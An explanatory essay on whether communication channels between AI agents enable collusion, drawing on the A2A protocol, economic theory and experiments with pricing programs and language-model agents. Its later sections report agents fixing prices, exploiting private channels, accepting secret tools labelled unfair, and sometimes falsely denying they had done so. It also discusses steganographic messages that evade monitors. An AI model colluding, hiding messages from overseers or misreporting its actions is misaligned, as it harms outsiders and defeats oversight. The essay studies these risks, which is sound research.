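# Do Communication Channels Between AI Agents Enable Collusion?

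## What is a channel between agents, and what counts as collusion?

AI agents that act for different people, or that work on the same task, can have channels for finding and talking to one another. Some argue that these channels make it easier for agents to collude or gain influence. Others respond that agents will communicate anyway, and that an approved, monitored channel at least lets people and other agents see what the agents send each other.

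In this dispute, an agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can act through tools. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives phone calls and online purchases as examples of what agents do. It distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from traditional software, which cannot adapt to a loosely worded request. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. One AI model can serve many principals at once, so the paper also uses the term "agent instance" for the model as it runs for one particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent may well be two instances of the same model with opposite instructions.

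It also matters who runs the system. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) distinguishes closed systems, where all the agents are under one party's control, from open ones, where agents from different developers register, look for partners and work together. The operator of a closed system can usually see every channel. No one has that access by default in an open system, and most of the hard questions about collusion between agents from unrelated parties arise there.

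### Four kinds of channel

A channel is any means by which one agent's output reaches another. The most familiar kind is the direct message, as when a traveller's agent asks a hotel's agent whether a room is free on Friday. A broadcast goes to many recipients at once. For example, a railway's agent might tell every travel-planning agent that a line has closed. Agents can also communicate through a shared store, such as a notes file that two coding agents both read and edit while working on the same program. Each acts on what the other wrote, even if they never message each other directly. A directory lists agents and how to reach them. Agents exchange little information through the directory itself, but it determines which agents can start a conversation with which others. A householder's agent might use one to find the agents of local plumbers.

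Channels between agents have three properties that vary independently, though people who argue about channels often conflate them. The first is whether the channel is provided, meaning that the system's designers deliberately gave it to the agents, or improvised, meaning that agents made it out of something with another purpose, as they did in incidents of 2026. The second is whether the channel leaves a log, and the third is whether anyone reads that log.

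A company can give its agents a message board and keep no record of what they post. It can also keep every message for years and read none of them until it is sued. Improvised channels can be well recorded too. If agents start leaving notes for one another in a shared calendar, its edit history may hold every word, though no one thinks to look there. The case for approved channels rests mostly on the third property, which requires someone to read the messages in time to act on them.

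Chan and colleagues define an "oversight layer" as a monitoring system that detects when an agent needs outside intervention, together with an interface through which someone, such as the user, a manager or a trusted automated system, can intervene. They concede that people may ignore alarms that are too frequent or too complicated, and they leave open who should have access to the information. A log with neither component may help an investigator afterwards, but it cannot stop anything by itself.

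### What Chan and colleagues propose

Oversight layers are part of what Chan and colleagues call agent infrastructure, the technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they interact with each other and the world. In their road safety analogy, training an agent to behave well is like training a driver, and agent infrastructure is like traffic lights and roundabouts.

Two items in the programme concern channels, and their names invite confusion. "Inter-agent communication" covers what this dispute is about. It comprises rules for how agents communicate and the technical systems underneath, namely a way of addressing agents and a protocol for messages. It should allow messages from one agent to another and, for important announcements, broadcasts. Chan and colleagues see three uses for it:

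- notification, as when an agent warns others that it has discovered a security vulnerability;
- cooperation, on shared projects or on problems that no agent can solve by acting alone;
- negotiation over the terms of an interaction, for instance how both sides will treat confidential information.

Existing services for humans do some of this badly. Opening a Gmail account takes a phone number, which an agent may not have.

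The same work defines an "agent channel" more narrowly, as a channel that separates agents' traffic from all other traffic when agents use an existing digital service such as Airbnb. It could be a special software interface or a reserved block of internet addresses. An operator could then monitor agents without having to distinguish their activity from people's. If a malicious prompt began to spread from agent to agent, the operator could close the agent channel without cutting off human users.

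Like any approved channel, this second proposal works only for the agents that use it, and Chan and colleagues accept that monitoring there may miss incidents elsewhere. They suggest making the agents' entrance more attractive by letting agents send more requests through it. They also thought in 2025 that the matter could be urgent. Developers had a reason to prefer a separate entrance because agents had trouble with websites built for people, but that reason weakens as agents learn to use the ordinary entrance. The agents we most want to monitor may also have the least reason to choose an approved channel.

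The limitations they admit for inter-agent communication are mostly those of email and the telephone. Broadcasts could become a source of spam, and scammers could use the addressing system to target particular agents. "Worms", malicious prompts that hijack an agent and make it pass them on, could spread through the channels. How bad these problems get will depend, they think, on countermeasures such as the ability to block an agent. They also worry that businesses that rely on advertising might favour protocols in which agents cannot easily block advertisements from other agents.

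Collusion does not appear among those limitations. Chan and colleagues come closest to raising it when they ask other researchers whether there is a way to ensure that messages contain no jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards) and no steganographic communications (messages concealed inside innocent-looking ones). They offer no answer. The question matters a good deal to the case for monitored channels, because a monitor could read every word of a steganographic exchange and still miss what the agents told each other. In discussing commitment devices (mechanisms such as escrow payments that hold parties to their promises), they also warn that better cooperation between agents could come at the expense of those outside the coalition.

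### A protocol already in use

Developers have since built a good part of this. The best-known example is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that lets agents from different companies find one another and hand over work. Google announced it on 9 April 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) says that the first stable version dates from 12 March 2026 and that the project moved on 17 August into the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation directs. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate.

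An exchange over A2A begins when one agent reads another's Agent Card, a machine-readable file that lists the agent's name, skills, address and authentication requirements. The card is normally stored at a fixed path on that agent's web domain. The first agent then authenticates itself and sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data. It receives either a direct reply or a "task", a unit of work with its own identifier that passes through defined states such as "working", "input required" and "completed". The results arrive as "artifacts", such as documents or images. The Agentic AI Foundation says all of this can happen "without a human brokering the handoff".

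A2A is thus mainly a system of direct messages. It has no standard interface for a directory, but other projects help find and identify agents. The *ARD Specification* (Agentic Resource Discovery) describes a search service that AI systems can use to find tools and agents. The Agent Name Service, which joined the Linux Foundation on 10 November 2026, builds on the internet's domain name system to verify who an agent is. GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring Verifiable Identity and Discovery* (2026) lists public log auditing among the subjects of the service's specification. Reading the messages that agents then send each other is a separate task from finding and identifying them.

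A2A doesn't assign that job either. It has no central operator, as Rijo points out, and neither agent sees the other's reasoning, memory or tools. The Agentic AI Foundation calls the exchange "observable", and a fixed message format makes logging easier, but whether anyone keeps or reads the log depends on the companies that run the agents or the platforms beneath them. In the terms set out above, A2A is a provided channel whose other two properties vary by installation.

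How much traffic A2A carries is unclear. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts more than 150 supporting organisations, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports production use in supply chains and financial services. Both are the project's own announcements, and an organisation can support a standard without using it. Rijo reports that 5 of 22 AI firms use it.

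### When cooperation becomes collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of groups of agents by the agents' goals and by what people want from them. A failure to cooperate is miscoordination if the agents have the same goal, and conflict if their goals differ. They define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems.

This is broader than the usual meaning in economics and law, where collusion is secretive cooperation between parties at the expense of others, typically in breach of some law, rule or ethical standard. Hammond and colleagues use the broader meaning partly because it may be hard to ascribe any intent to a simple trading algorithm, and existing law may not cover what AI systems do. Also, textbook colluders are rivals who stop competing, whereas AI agents may have compatible goals from the start. Suppose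 one agent writes code, a second checks it, and both have the goal of finishing the project. If the checker approves bad code, the check has failed even though the agents were never rivals. This possibility particularly worries Hammond and colleagues because several AI safety methods depend on AI systems not cooperating with each other.

The term "unwanted" leaves unclear who has to object. Collusion is more usefully defined as cooperation between agents that harms outsiders or defeats rules their principals or overseers meant them to follow.

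The definition of collusion has to mention people and rules rather than channels, because agents can use the same channel for both harmless messages and collusion. For example, two agents might each run an online shop for a different owner and be able to send each other direct messages. On Monday, the first agent writes that the checkout software in both shops has a security hole and that the other shop should update it. On Tuesday, it offers to keep a certain kettle at 40 euros if the second agent does the same, and the second agent agrees. The address, message format and log are the same on both days. The warning harms neither the owners nor their customers, and either owner would gladly have authorised it, but the price agreement takes money from customers who had no part in the conversation.

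The owners might be just as glad about Tuesday's message, and might even have ordered it. The definition therefore counts harm to outsiders separately, even when a principal permits it. By contrast, the agent that approves bad code may harm no outsider on a given day, but it defeats a rule that its overseers relied on. A monitor therefore needs information about what the principals and overseers allowed and who could be harmed, as well as the text of the message.

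### Collusion without a message

Tuesday's bargain is explicit collusion because the agents agreed on it through messages. Collusion can also be tacit, where the parties reach it without messages, by watching and responding to one another's actions. For example, one shop raises its price, the other follows, and both learn that undercutting brings quick retaliation.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with petrol stations in Germany, where pricing algorithms came into wide use from 2017. The algorithms set prices from data such as past prices, information about competitors and the weather. Hammond and colleagues summarise research by Assad and colleagues, which found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% in non-monopoly markets. They conclude that the results "strongly suggest" that the algorithms learned to collude. That wording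 seems about right, because collusion would raise margins, but no one directly observed an agreement between the algorithms.

Agents can also react to each other without colluding. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at 24 million dollars. The programs exchanged no messages, and although prices rose, the sellers did not benefit, because no customer would pay that much.

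The line between tacit and explicit collusion may also be harder to draw for AI agents than for people. It depends on whether the parties communicate, and Hammond and colleagues note that AI agents can communicate in ways very different from humans. They also note that two agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause, without communication. For example, two instances of the same model, given the same market data, might settle on the same high price because they process the data in the same way. An investigator who finds matching prices and an empty message log would not know whether the agents had responded to each other's moves, used an unlogged channel, or reached the same decision independently.

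## Why would being able to talk make collusion easier?

Economists usually explain collusion with a repeated game, a model in which the same sellers set prices repeatedly and can respond to each other's past prices. Suppose n identical sellers offer the same good and customers buy only from the cheapest. If all of them charge the monopoly price (the price a single seller would choose), they split the monopoly profit π and each earns π/n per period. Any seller could instead undercut the rest by a cent and take nearly all of π in that period. The others then cut their prices to cost permanently, and nobody earns a profit again.

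Whether undercutting pays depends on how much a seller cares about later periods. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one euro of profit in the next period. At δ = 0.9, a euro next period is worth 90 cents now, and a euro the period after that is worth 81 cents. An impatient seller has a low δ, and so does a seller who thinks the market may close soon. Keeping to the arrangement brings in π/n now, δπ/n next period and so on, which adds up to (π/n)/(1 − δ). Undercutting brings in π once. So collusion holds if

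(π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, or more simply δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, and ten need at least 0.9. Collusion is harder to sustain in a larger group because each member's share shrinks while the reward for cheating stays the same.

This condition does not refer to messages, and Fonseca and Normann (2012) point out in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* that economists have applied it to cartels whether or not their members talk. No court will enforce a price-fixing agreement, so a promise to keep prices high does not change the incentive to break it. Antitrust law, however, treats talk between competitors as central to a case.

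### What happens when cheating takes time to notice

Part of the answer is that the condition assumes the others notice an undercutter after a single period. Suppose three sellers earn 4 each per period, and an undercutter takes all 12 for the k periods it takes the others to notice. Cheating then earns 12(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) in total, compared with 4/(1 − δ) for keeping to the arrangement, so collusion holds if δ^k ≥ 2/3. The threshold for δ is about 0.67 when k = 1, as before, and rises to about 0.87 when k = 3.

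Sellers with a discount factor of 0.8 fall between the two. Each values the collusive arrangement at 20. Cheating is worth 12 if the others notice after one period, but about 29 if they take three, so the arrangement collapses when detection is that slow.

If these sellers have a channel and each truthfully reports its price at the end of every period, k falls from 3 to 1. The threshold falls with it, so some sellers who could not have colluded before now can. But a seller that undercuts the others has a reason to lie, because it earns 12 a period for as long as they believe its reports.

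### Four jobs a channel can do

A channel can help colluders find partners, choose one arrangement among many, and share private information, as well as catch cheats.

The model above assumes a fixed set of partners. In practice, colluders have to find one another, and if customers always buy from the cheapest seller, the group has to include every seller. Three shops gain nothing from fixing a price if a fourth sells at cost. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of French mobile telephony, where three operators had coordinated on avoiding low-cost plans. When a fourth, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012, all three launched cheap brands to protect their market share. A directory could help agents complete a group quickly, but the theory barely covers this, because most of its models start with a fixed set of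 sellers.

Talking can help sellers choose an arrangement. The condition for sustaining collusion does not depend on the collusive price, because a lower price reduces the gain from cheating and the gain from cooperating in the same proportion. Sellers who are patient enough to sustain a price of 100 could therefore also sustain 40 or 73. They might all charge the same price, or take turns being the cheapest. Sellers who cannot talk have to guess which arrangement the others have in mind, and one who guesses too high sells nothing that day. A single message can settle which one to use. Fonseca and Normann note that economists agree talk helps when people only need to coordinate, but disagree about its effect when each party is also tempted to cheat.

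Private information is another obstacle to collusion. A seller knows its own costs, stock and orders, but usually not its rivals'. If it loses customers and lowers its price to win them back, its rivals may mistake this for cheating and start a price war. The seller could avoid the price war by explaining the cut beforehand, if its rivals believe the explanation.

Verifiable facts may help colluders less than unverifiable talk does. In an experiment reported in *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thoni, 2020), people played firms that choose how much to sell. Market prices rose only slightly when the firms could exchange hard (verifiable) information, but substantially when they could exchange soft (unverifiable) information. A rule that stopped competitors from sharing sales data but let them discuss their plans would have left most of the price increase in place.

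### Why would anyone believe the reports?

Soft information is close to what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send, commit the sender to nothing and cannot be verified. The undercutter's report in the example above is also cheap talk, so one would expect the other sellers to ignore it.

Awaya and Krishna (2016), in *On Communication and Collusion*, show that they need not. They use a model of secret price cuts that George Stigler proposed in 1964, in which firms observe neither the prices nor the sales of their rivals. Sales also vary by chance, so a firm that has a bad month can't tell whether a rival undercut it or customers just stayed at home. For a given discount factor, Awaya and Krishna identify conditions under which cheap talk makes near-perfect collusion possible, while every equilibrium without it falls short by a definite margin. (An equilibrium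 is a set of strategies from which no firm gains by departing alone.)

The firms in the model report their sales to each other every period. When they charge the same price, their sales move together because the same changes in demand affect both. If only one firm cuts its price, their sales become less correlated. The firms can therefore compare reports, keep prices high as long as the figures roughly agree, and start a price war when they don't.

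For example, suppose two shops with equal prices each sell 50 to 150 kettles a week, and their sales are always nearly equal. A shop that sold 90 knows that its rival sold about 90 too, so the true figure is the one most likely to match its rival's report. If the shop secretly cuts its price and sells 170, it can't estimate its rival's sales nearly as well from its own. The rival might have sold 30 or 80. The shop can lie, but it doesn't know which false figure would match. Honest shops therefore have reason to tell the truth, and a dishonest one has trouble hiding its price cut, even though nobody verifies the figures.

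This answers the question about truthful reports, but only for markets where the firms' sales are closely related when their prices are equal. Otherwise, comparing reports would reveal little. *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) extends the argument beyond pricing to other repeated games in which each player has only private signals of what the others did. Without communication, the players' payoffs stay near what they could get in a single round. How near depends on the discount factor and the quality of the signals. With cheap talk, under further conditions, the players can get close to the best joint outcome.

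When sellers can all see each other's prices, as on many online marketplaces, a communication channel does much less to help them detect cheating. If the channel still raises prices there, it must do so in some other way.

### What people do when they can chat

Fonseca and Normann tested a market of that second kind with 168 students at the University of Exeter. The students acted as sellers of an identical good, in groups of two, four, six or eight. In every period, each seller chose a whole-number price from 0 to 100. The seller with the lowest price served all 300 simulated customers, and tied sellers split the profit. Sellers had no costs, and everyone saw all the prices after each period. The groups stayed together for 29 periods without communication and another 24 in which they could exchange typed messages for one minute before setting prices. From the twenty-first period of each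 part, there was a 5/6 chance of another period, which can serve as a discount factor of about 0.83.

| Sellers | Lowest δ at which collusion holds | Average selling price without chat | Average selling price with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Prices rose in all 24 groups once chat was available. Practice does not explain the rise, because in other groups of four that never got to chat, prices averaged only 5.7 in the second part.

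The repeated-game condition predicts these results poorly. Four sellers need a discount factor of 0.75 to sustain a price of 100 without talking. They had 0.83, yet they competed the price down almost to cost. Eight sellers need 0.88 and had less, but with chat they still averaged more than half the monopoly price. The condition describes which arrangements would last if everyone expected everyone else to follow them, but not how people come to expect that. The chat seems to have created this expectation. It cannot have helped sellers detect cheating faster, because every seller already saw every price.

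In the transcripts, sellers often proposed a price of 100 immediately, and 14 of the 24 groups reached it in the first period with chat. In five groups, the sellers agreed to take turns charging 99 while the others charged 100, and no one in those groups ever broke the agreement.

Sellers also used the chat to repair agreements after someone cheated. In 19 cases a seller undercut an established price of 100 by charging 99, and in eight of those the group kept the price from falling further in the next period. In one pair, the cheat apologised and offered to let the other seller be the cheaper one next time. Some theorists had expected such forgiveness to weaken cartels, since sellers who count on it have less to fear from cheating. One group of eight sellers fit this prediction. It held a price of 100 for twelve periods, then forgave one seller for charging 99, and forgave again as others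 followed. Two members eventually carried out their threat to charge nothing, but this had no effect, and the price averaged 38.4 for the rest of the session. Across the whole experiment, though, talking helped sellers collude far more than it hindered them.

The effect also continued after communication ended. Fonseca and Normann let six other groups of four chat at first, then had them continue without it. These groups averaged 67.0 after the chat ended, against 6.0 for groups of four who had never talked. Prices drifted downwards, and results differed a great deal between groups, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even so, closing a channel may not undo an understanding the parties have already reached.

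Pairs gained least from talking, about 43 points, because they already did fairly well in silence, while groups of four gained most, about 75. Sellers who could be fined for talking would weigh the fine against this gain, so cartels may be most common in markets where silent collusion fails but talking still works. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) makes the same argument, using an experiment in which two, four or six firms chose quantities instead of prices. Silent collusion was again easier with two firms.

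Some kinds of channel support collusion better than others. Fonseca and Normann cite earlier experiments in which one-sided price announcements lost their influence over time, while open discussion among all the sellers kept prices high. Their own experiment gave collusion close to ideal conditions, since the chat was free and legal, nobody outside the group took part, and all sellers had the same costs. They warn against treating the exact figures as a guide to real markets.

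### High prices without any messages

Keeping agents from talking would be a fairly reliable safeguard if silent sellers in larger groups always failed to collude. The best-known reason to doubt that safeguard comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). In this study, simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market, with no instruction to collude and no way to exchange messages.

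The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), the long-run profit it expects from charging price a in situation s, where the situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged last period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. A program begins by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to whichever price has the highest estimate. After each period it updates the entry it has just used:

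new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate in the next situation).

The learning rate α determines how much weight the latest result gets. The rival enters the formula only through the prices it charged.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level. Across a wide range of settings, two such sellers scored between 70% and 90%. Three or four sellers scored lower, but their profits were still well above the competitive level. When they lowered δ to 0.35, so that the programs gave little weight to future profits, the figure for two sellers fell to 16%, broadly as the theory predicts.

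Calvano and colleagues did not take high prices alone as proof of collusion, since badly designed programs might fail to learn that a price cut would be profitable. To test for it, they forced one program to undercut the other for a period. The rival cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. The researchers interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness, much as in the repeated-game model.

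### Did the programs really learn to punish?

Later work has confirmed the high prices but disputed the punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market. On average, prices settled two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. After one program was forced to cut its price, its rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and both prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006.

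However, the rival usually reacted in the same way when a program was forced to raise its price, as Epivent and Lambin had already found. If a seller punishes its rival even for moving towards the cartel price, it is not clear that the punishment defends the cartel. In about nine pairs out of ten, the programs would have returned to the same pattern from any combination of prices, so their return to it after a price cut is not evidence of forgiveness.

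Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best deviation against each program. A one-period price cut like the one Calvano and colleagues tested was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best deviation raised profits by 17.5% on average. If that is right, the programs kept their prices high because they had never found the profitable way to deviate, not because the rival's response deterred them.

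Calvano and colleagues had found much less room for improvement. In about half their sessions, neither program could have done better against the other, and the average loss was around 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute those figures. They trained most of their programs differently, with a fixed number of steps and regular restarts, and repeated the analysis with the original training method for only five pairs. So I would treat the 17.5% as strong evidence about their own programs but weaker evidence about those of Calvano and colleagues.

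Other researchers have traced the high prices to the way the programs learn. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) summarises work by Asker and colleagues on a simpler version of Q-learning. Their programs priced competitively when they received feedback on all the prices they might have charged, but set high prices when they received only partial feedback that misled them. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Abada and colleagues found no collusion among Q-learning programs that experimented enough. It also finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

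*Learning to Charge More* (2025) argues theoretically that Q-learning sellers can, with some positive probability, get stuck at high prices forever without communicating, and that tests that look for punishment can miss this. A regulator would also have no messages to intercept. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) explains that some computer scientists call any such outcome collusion because the reason for a high price makes no difference to the customer. Under the definition used here, collusion requires cooperation, and two programs that each overlook a profitable price cut are making mistakes rather than cooperating.

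Evidence from real markets fits more than one of these accounts. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that margins at German petrol stations with one local rival rose only after both competitors had adopted pricing software. That suggests the programs were interacting, but it doesn't show whether they had learned to punish each other.

### What silent coordination lacks

In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, pairs of programs with mid-range settings took 850,000 periods on average to settle, although prices began to rise much earlier. Two shops that changed their prices once an hour would need 97 years. Calvano and colleagues deliberately chose a slow method to see what the programs would eventually learn, and they describe the time scale as an open issue. By contrast, more than half of the student groups reached the monopoly price after a minute's chat. The students started with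 an understanding of markets that the programs lacked, but students who could not chat made no progress toward that price in groups of four or more.

The programs' training was also of little use with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze their trained programs and paired each with one from a different run. The average price had been 67% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and it fell to 13%. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar collapse when they re-matched programs that could keep learning, and coordination recovered only after tens of thousands more periods.

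In an open system, where an agent may deal with a different stranger every hour, this kind of silent coordination would have little time to develop. But an explicit proposal such as "100 each, starting now" works at a first meeting if both agents understand it and expect to deal with each other again.

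## Do language-model agents collude more when they can talk?

The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied could only post prices. Agents built on large language models, AI systems trained to read and write text, can also make explicit proposals, as the Exeter students did. They also start with some knowledge of how cartels work. The obvious way to test whether a channel makes them collude is to run the same game with the same models, once with the channel and once without it.

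### An auction with messages on and off

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated metals market. Five buyers and five sellers, all instances of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, traded for 30 rounds. Each lot of metal cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to the buyer, and each agent could trade at most one lot per round. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices and set each trade's price halfway between the two.

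In ten sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, who read it before the next round. In another ten, the sellers had no channel. The prompt told every seller to maximize its company's profit by the last round. It did not suggest using the messages to collude, though the researchers expected capable models to take the channel alone as a nudge to do so.

To measure intent, the researchers had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, score each seller's written reasoning for coordination from 1 to 4, with the messages removed. Sellers who could talk scored significantly higher. Their average asking price also stayed above 90 dollars, which the researchers treat as the competitive price, and their asking prices moved closer together over the session. Sellers without the channel showed some inclination to coordinate, but after the first ten rounds they no longer asked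 for more than 90 dollars.

The effect on actual trades is much less clear:

| | Average trade price (95% interval) | Total profit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers could message | 90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | 450.60 (380.92 to 521.33) |
| Sellers could not message | 87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | 612.82 (385.01 to 919.44) |

A rough calculation from the two price intervals puts the difference at 2.81 dollars, give or take about 3, so the channel may have raised prices by nearly 6 dollars or not at all. The sellers who could talk also earned less on average, although the profit intervals overlap widely. They agreed on high asking prices and then had trouble finding buyers. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests that they sold only a little over half as many lots as the sellers who could not talk.

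The buyers here were also language models and could wait for a better offer, whereas the simulated customers in the Exeter experiment bought at any price up to 100. When Agrawal and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 sellers with a channel against both GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet buyers, average profit was 602.57. So changing the buyers affected the sellers' profit about as much as the channel did.

The benchmark of 90 dollars is also only the midpoint of a range, since with five buyers, five sellers and one lot each, any price between 80 and 100 would clear the market. An average price of 90.52 therefore does not show that buyers paid more than they would have under competition. The comparison between the two conditions doesn't depend on the benchmark. It supports the conclusion that the channel made these sellers try harder to coordinate, but the effect on what buyers paid is uncertain.

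### A private channel inside a team

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied teams whose members were all instructed to cooperate, unlike rivals in a market, who have an obvious motive to collude. The tasks were scheduling meetings, allocating software tickets and transferring hospital patients. The agents discussed each task over several rounds and then chose their actions.

In the control condition, all the agents talked on one public channel. In the test condition, two of them also had a private channel. Unlike the auction, which compared talk with silence, this experiment tests the effect of adding private talk to public talk.

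To detect collusion in what the agents did, the researchers used regret. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by changing its own action while everyone else's stayed the same. The pair's advantage is then

advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair.

If each member of the pair could have gained 1 more point and each of the others could have gained 4 more, the pair's advantage is 3. If this advantage rises after the private channel opens, the pair did better relative to the rest of the team.

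Nakamura and colleagues tested nineteen models with ten random seeds and two runs per seed. The pair's advantage rose in eleven of the models. They conclude that most models tend to collude when given a secret channel, which they call "unprompted collusion". The count by itself is weak evidence. If the channel had no effect and the advantage rose or fell at random, eleven or more of nineteen models would show a rise about one time in three.

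It's also doubtful that everything they measured was collusion. A sensible division of labour isn't collusion if it harms no one and breaks no rule. In one message that they present as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent tells its partner that it will take the job of copying posters, which suits its skills, and proposes that they avoid duplicating work, as a good colleague would. Without instructions to favour themselves, the pairs also did little damage to the team's overall result.

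The experiment also cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of the extra opportunity to talk, as Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge. Two agents with a second public channel might have gained just as much. Most teams consisted of copies of one model, so the results may not apply to open systems.

### Offering agents a secret alliance

In both of those experiments, the researchers gave the agents a channel. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) made the channel optional, told the agents it was unfair, and recorded whether they accepted it.

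The experiments used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and claim that they match the target card for the round. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses a challenge risks elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples on a grid. The apples stop growing if the nearby river becomes too polluted, so somebody has to spend time cleaning it. Players can also "zap" a neighbour, freezing them for five steps.

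One player was offered a secret tool that it could share with a partner of its choice. The tool was either a private communication channel or a "secret strategic hint", which gave both partners the same advice but no way to exchange messages. The standard offer explicitly described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Both agents had to consent, and neither faced a penalty for refusing.

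Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the four smallest accepted all 500 offers of each tool. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused every offer. Both began to accept when the text described the same tool neutrally, as private and exclusive but without the word "unfair" or any mention of fighting the other players. The choices of four newer models, which Zeng and Rudzicz tested separately, also depended heavily on the wording.

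| Acceptance (%) | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hint, described as unfair | Hint, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 58 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

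Each figure in the first three rows is based on 100 offers, and each figure in the last four on 50. Some of the figures for the newer models varied considerably with small changes to the prompt's wording. For example, the 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol has a standard deviation of 14.8 percentage points across five versions of the prompt.

Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer throughout. They argue that the neutral offer is more realistic because someone who wanted agents to collude would have no reason to label the tool unfair. That is a reasonable point about attackers, but an agent that accepts a private channel under neutral wording has not yet colluded with anyone. In a bluffing game, it may reasonably assume that the tool is part of the rules. Accepting the tool is harder to excuse when it is labeled unfair.

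However, the models didn't accept every neutrally worded tool. When Zeng and Rudzicz offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B two harmless tools, described in similar language and open to all players, the models accepted them between 0% and 37% of the time. In the main experiment, the larger models' acceptance rate fell to 16% or less when the offer raised ethical concerns about the tool.

Agents that were willing to collude did not always find a partner. GPT-4.1 accepted every standard offer of a channel, but only 30% of those offers led to a working alliance, because it often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner and Claude refused. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 23% for the same reason. In a group of mixed models, one that refuses therefore gives the others some protection, at least when the invitation openly states its purpose.

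Some models later denied having accepted the secret tools. Zeng and Rudzicz continued recorded conversations in which the newer models had accepted them, asking each agent whether it had done so. The agent said no in 72 of 456 continuations, nearly always when the observer supposedly had only the agent's own report to go on. Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time in that situation. It often denied accepting fair tools as well, so its denials may not be attempts to protect an alliance.

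### What the secret channel changed

Zeng and Rudzicz then had agents play the games with access to the tools. They used four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models in the acceptance tests, and ran each condition three times. Each run of Liar's Bar had 50 games, with the tools available from game 20. Each run of Cleanup had 20 games, with the channel available from game 5 and the hint from game 10. Control runs had no tools.

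| Average score per game, before → after | The allied pair | The other two players |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, no tool | 8.36 → 8.65 | 3.90 → 3.89 |
| Liar's Bar, channel | 10.33 → 31.80 | 2.99 → 3.06 |
| Liar's Bar, hint | 11.88 → 21.89 | 2.36 → 3.08 |
| Cleanup, no tool | 6.33 → 5.96 | 5.33 → 5.84 |
| Cleanup, channel | 6.79 → 5.87 | 5.54 → 0.32 |
| Cleanup, hint | 6.35 → 6.61 | 6.19 → 0.06 |

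(For Cleanup, the control row uses the same players and the same dividing point as the channel row. The hint had a different pair of allies, whose control scores were similarly stable.)

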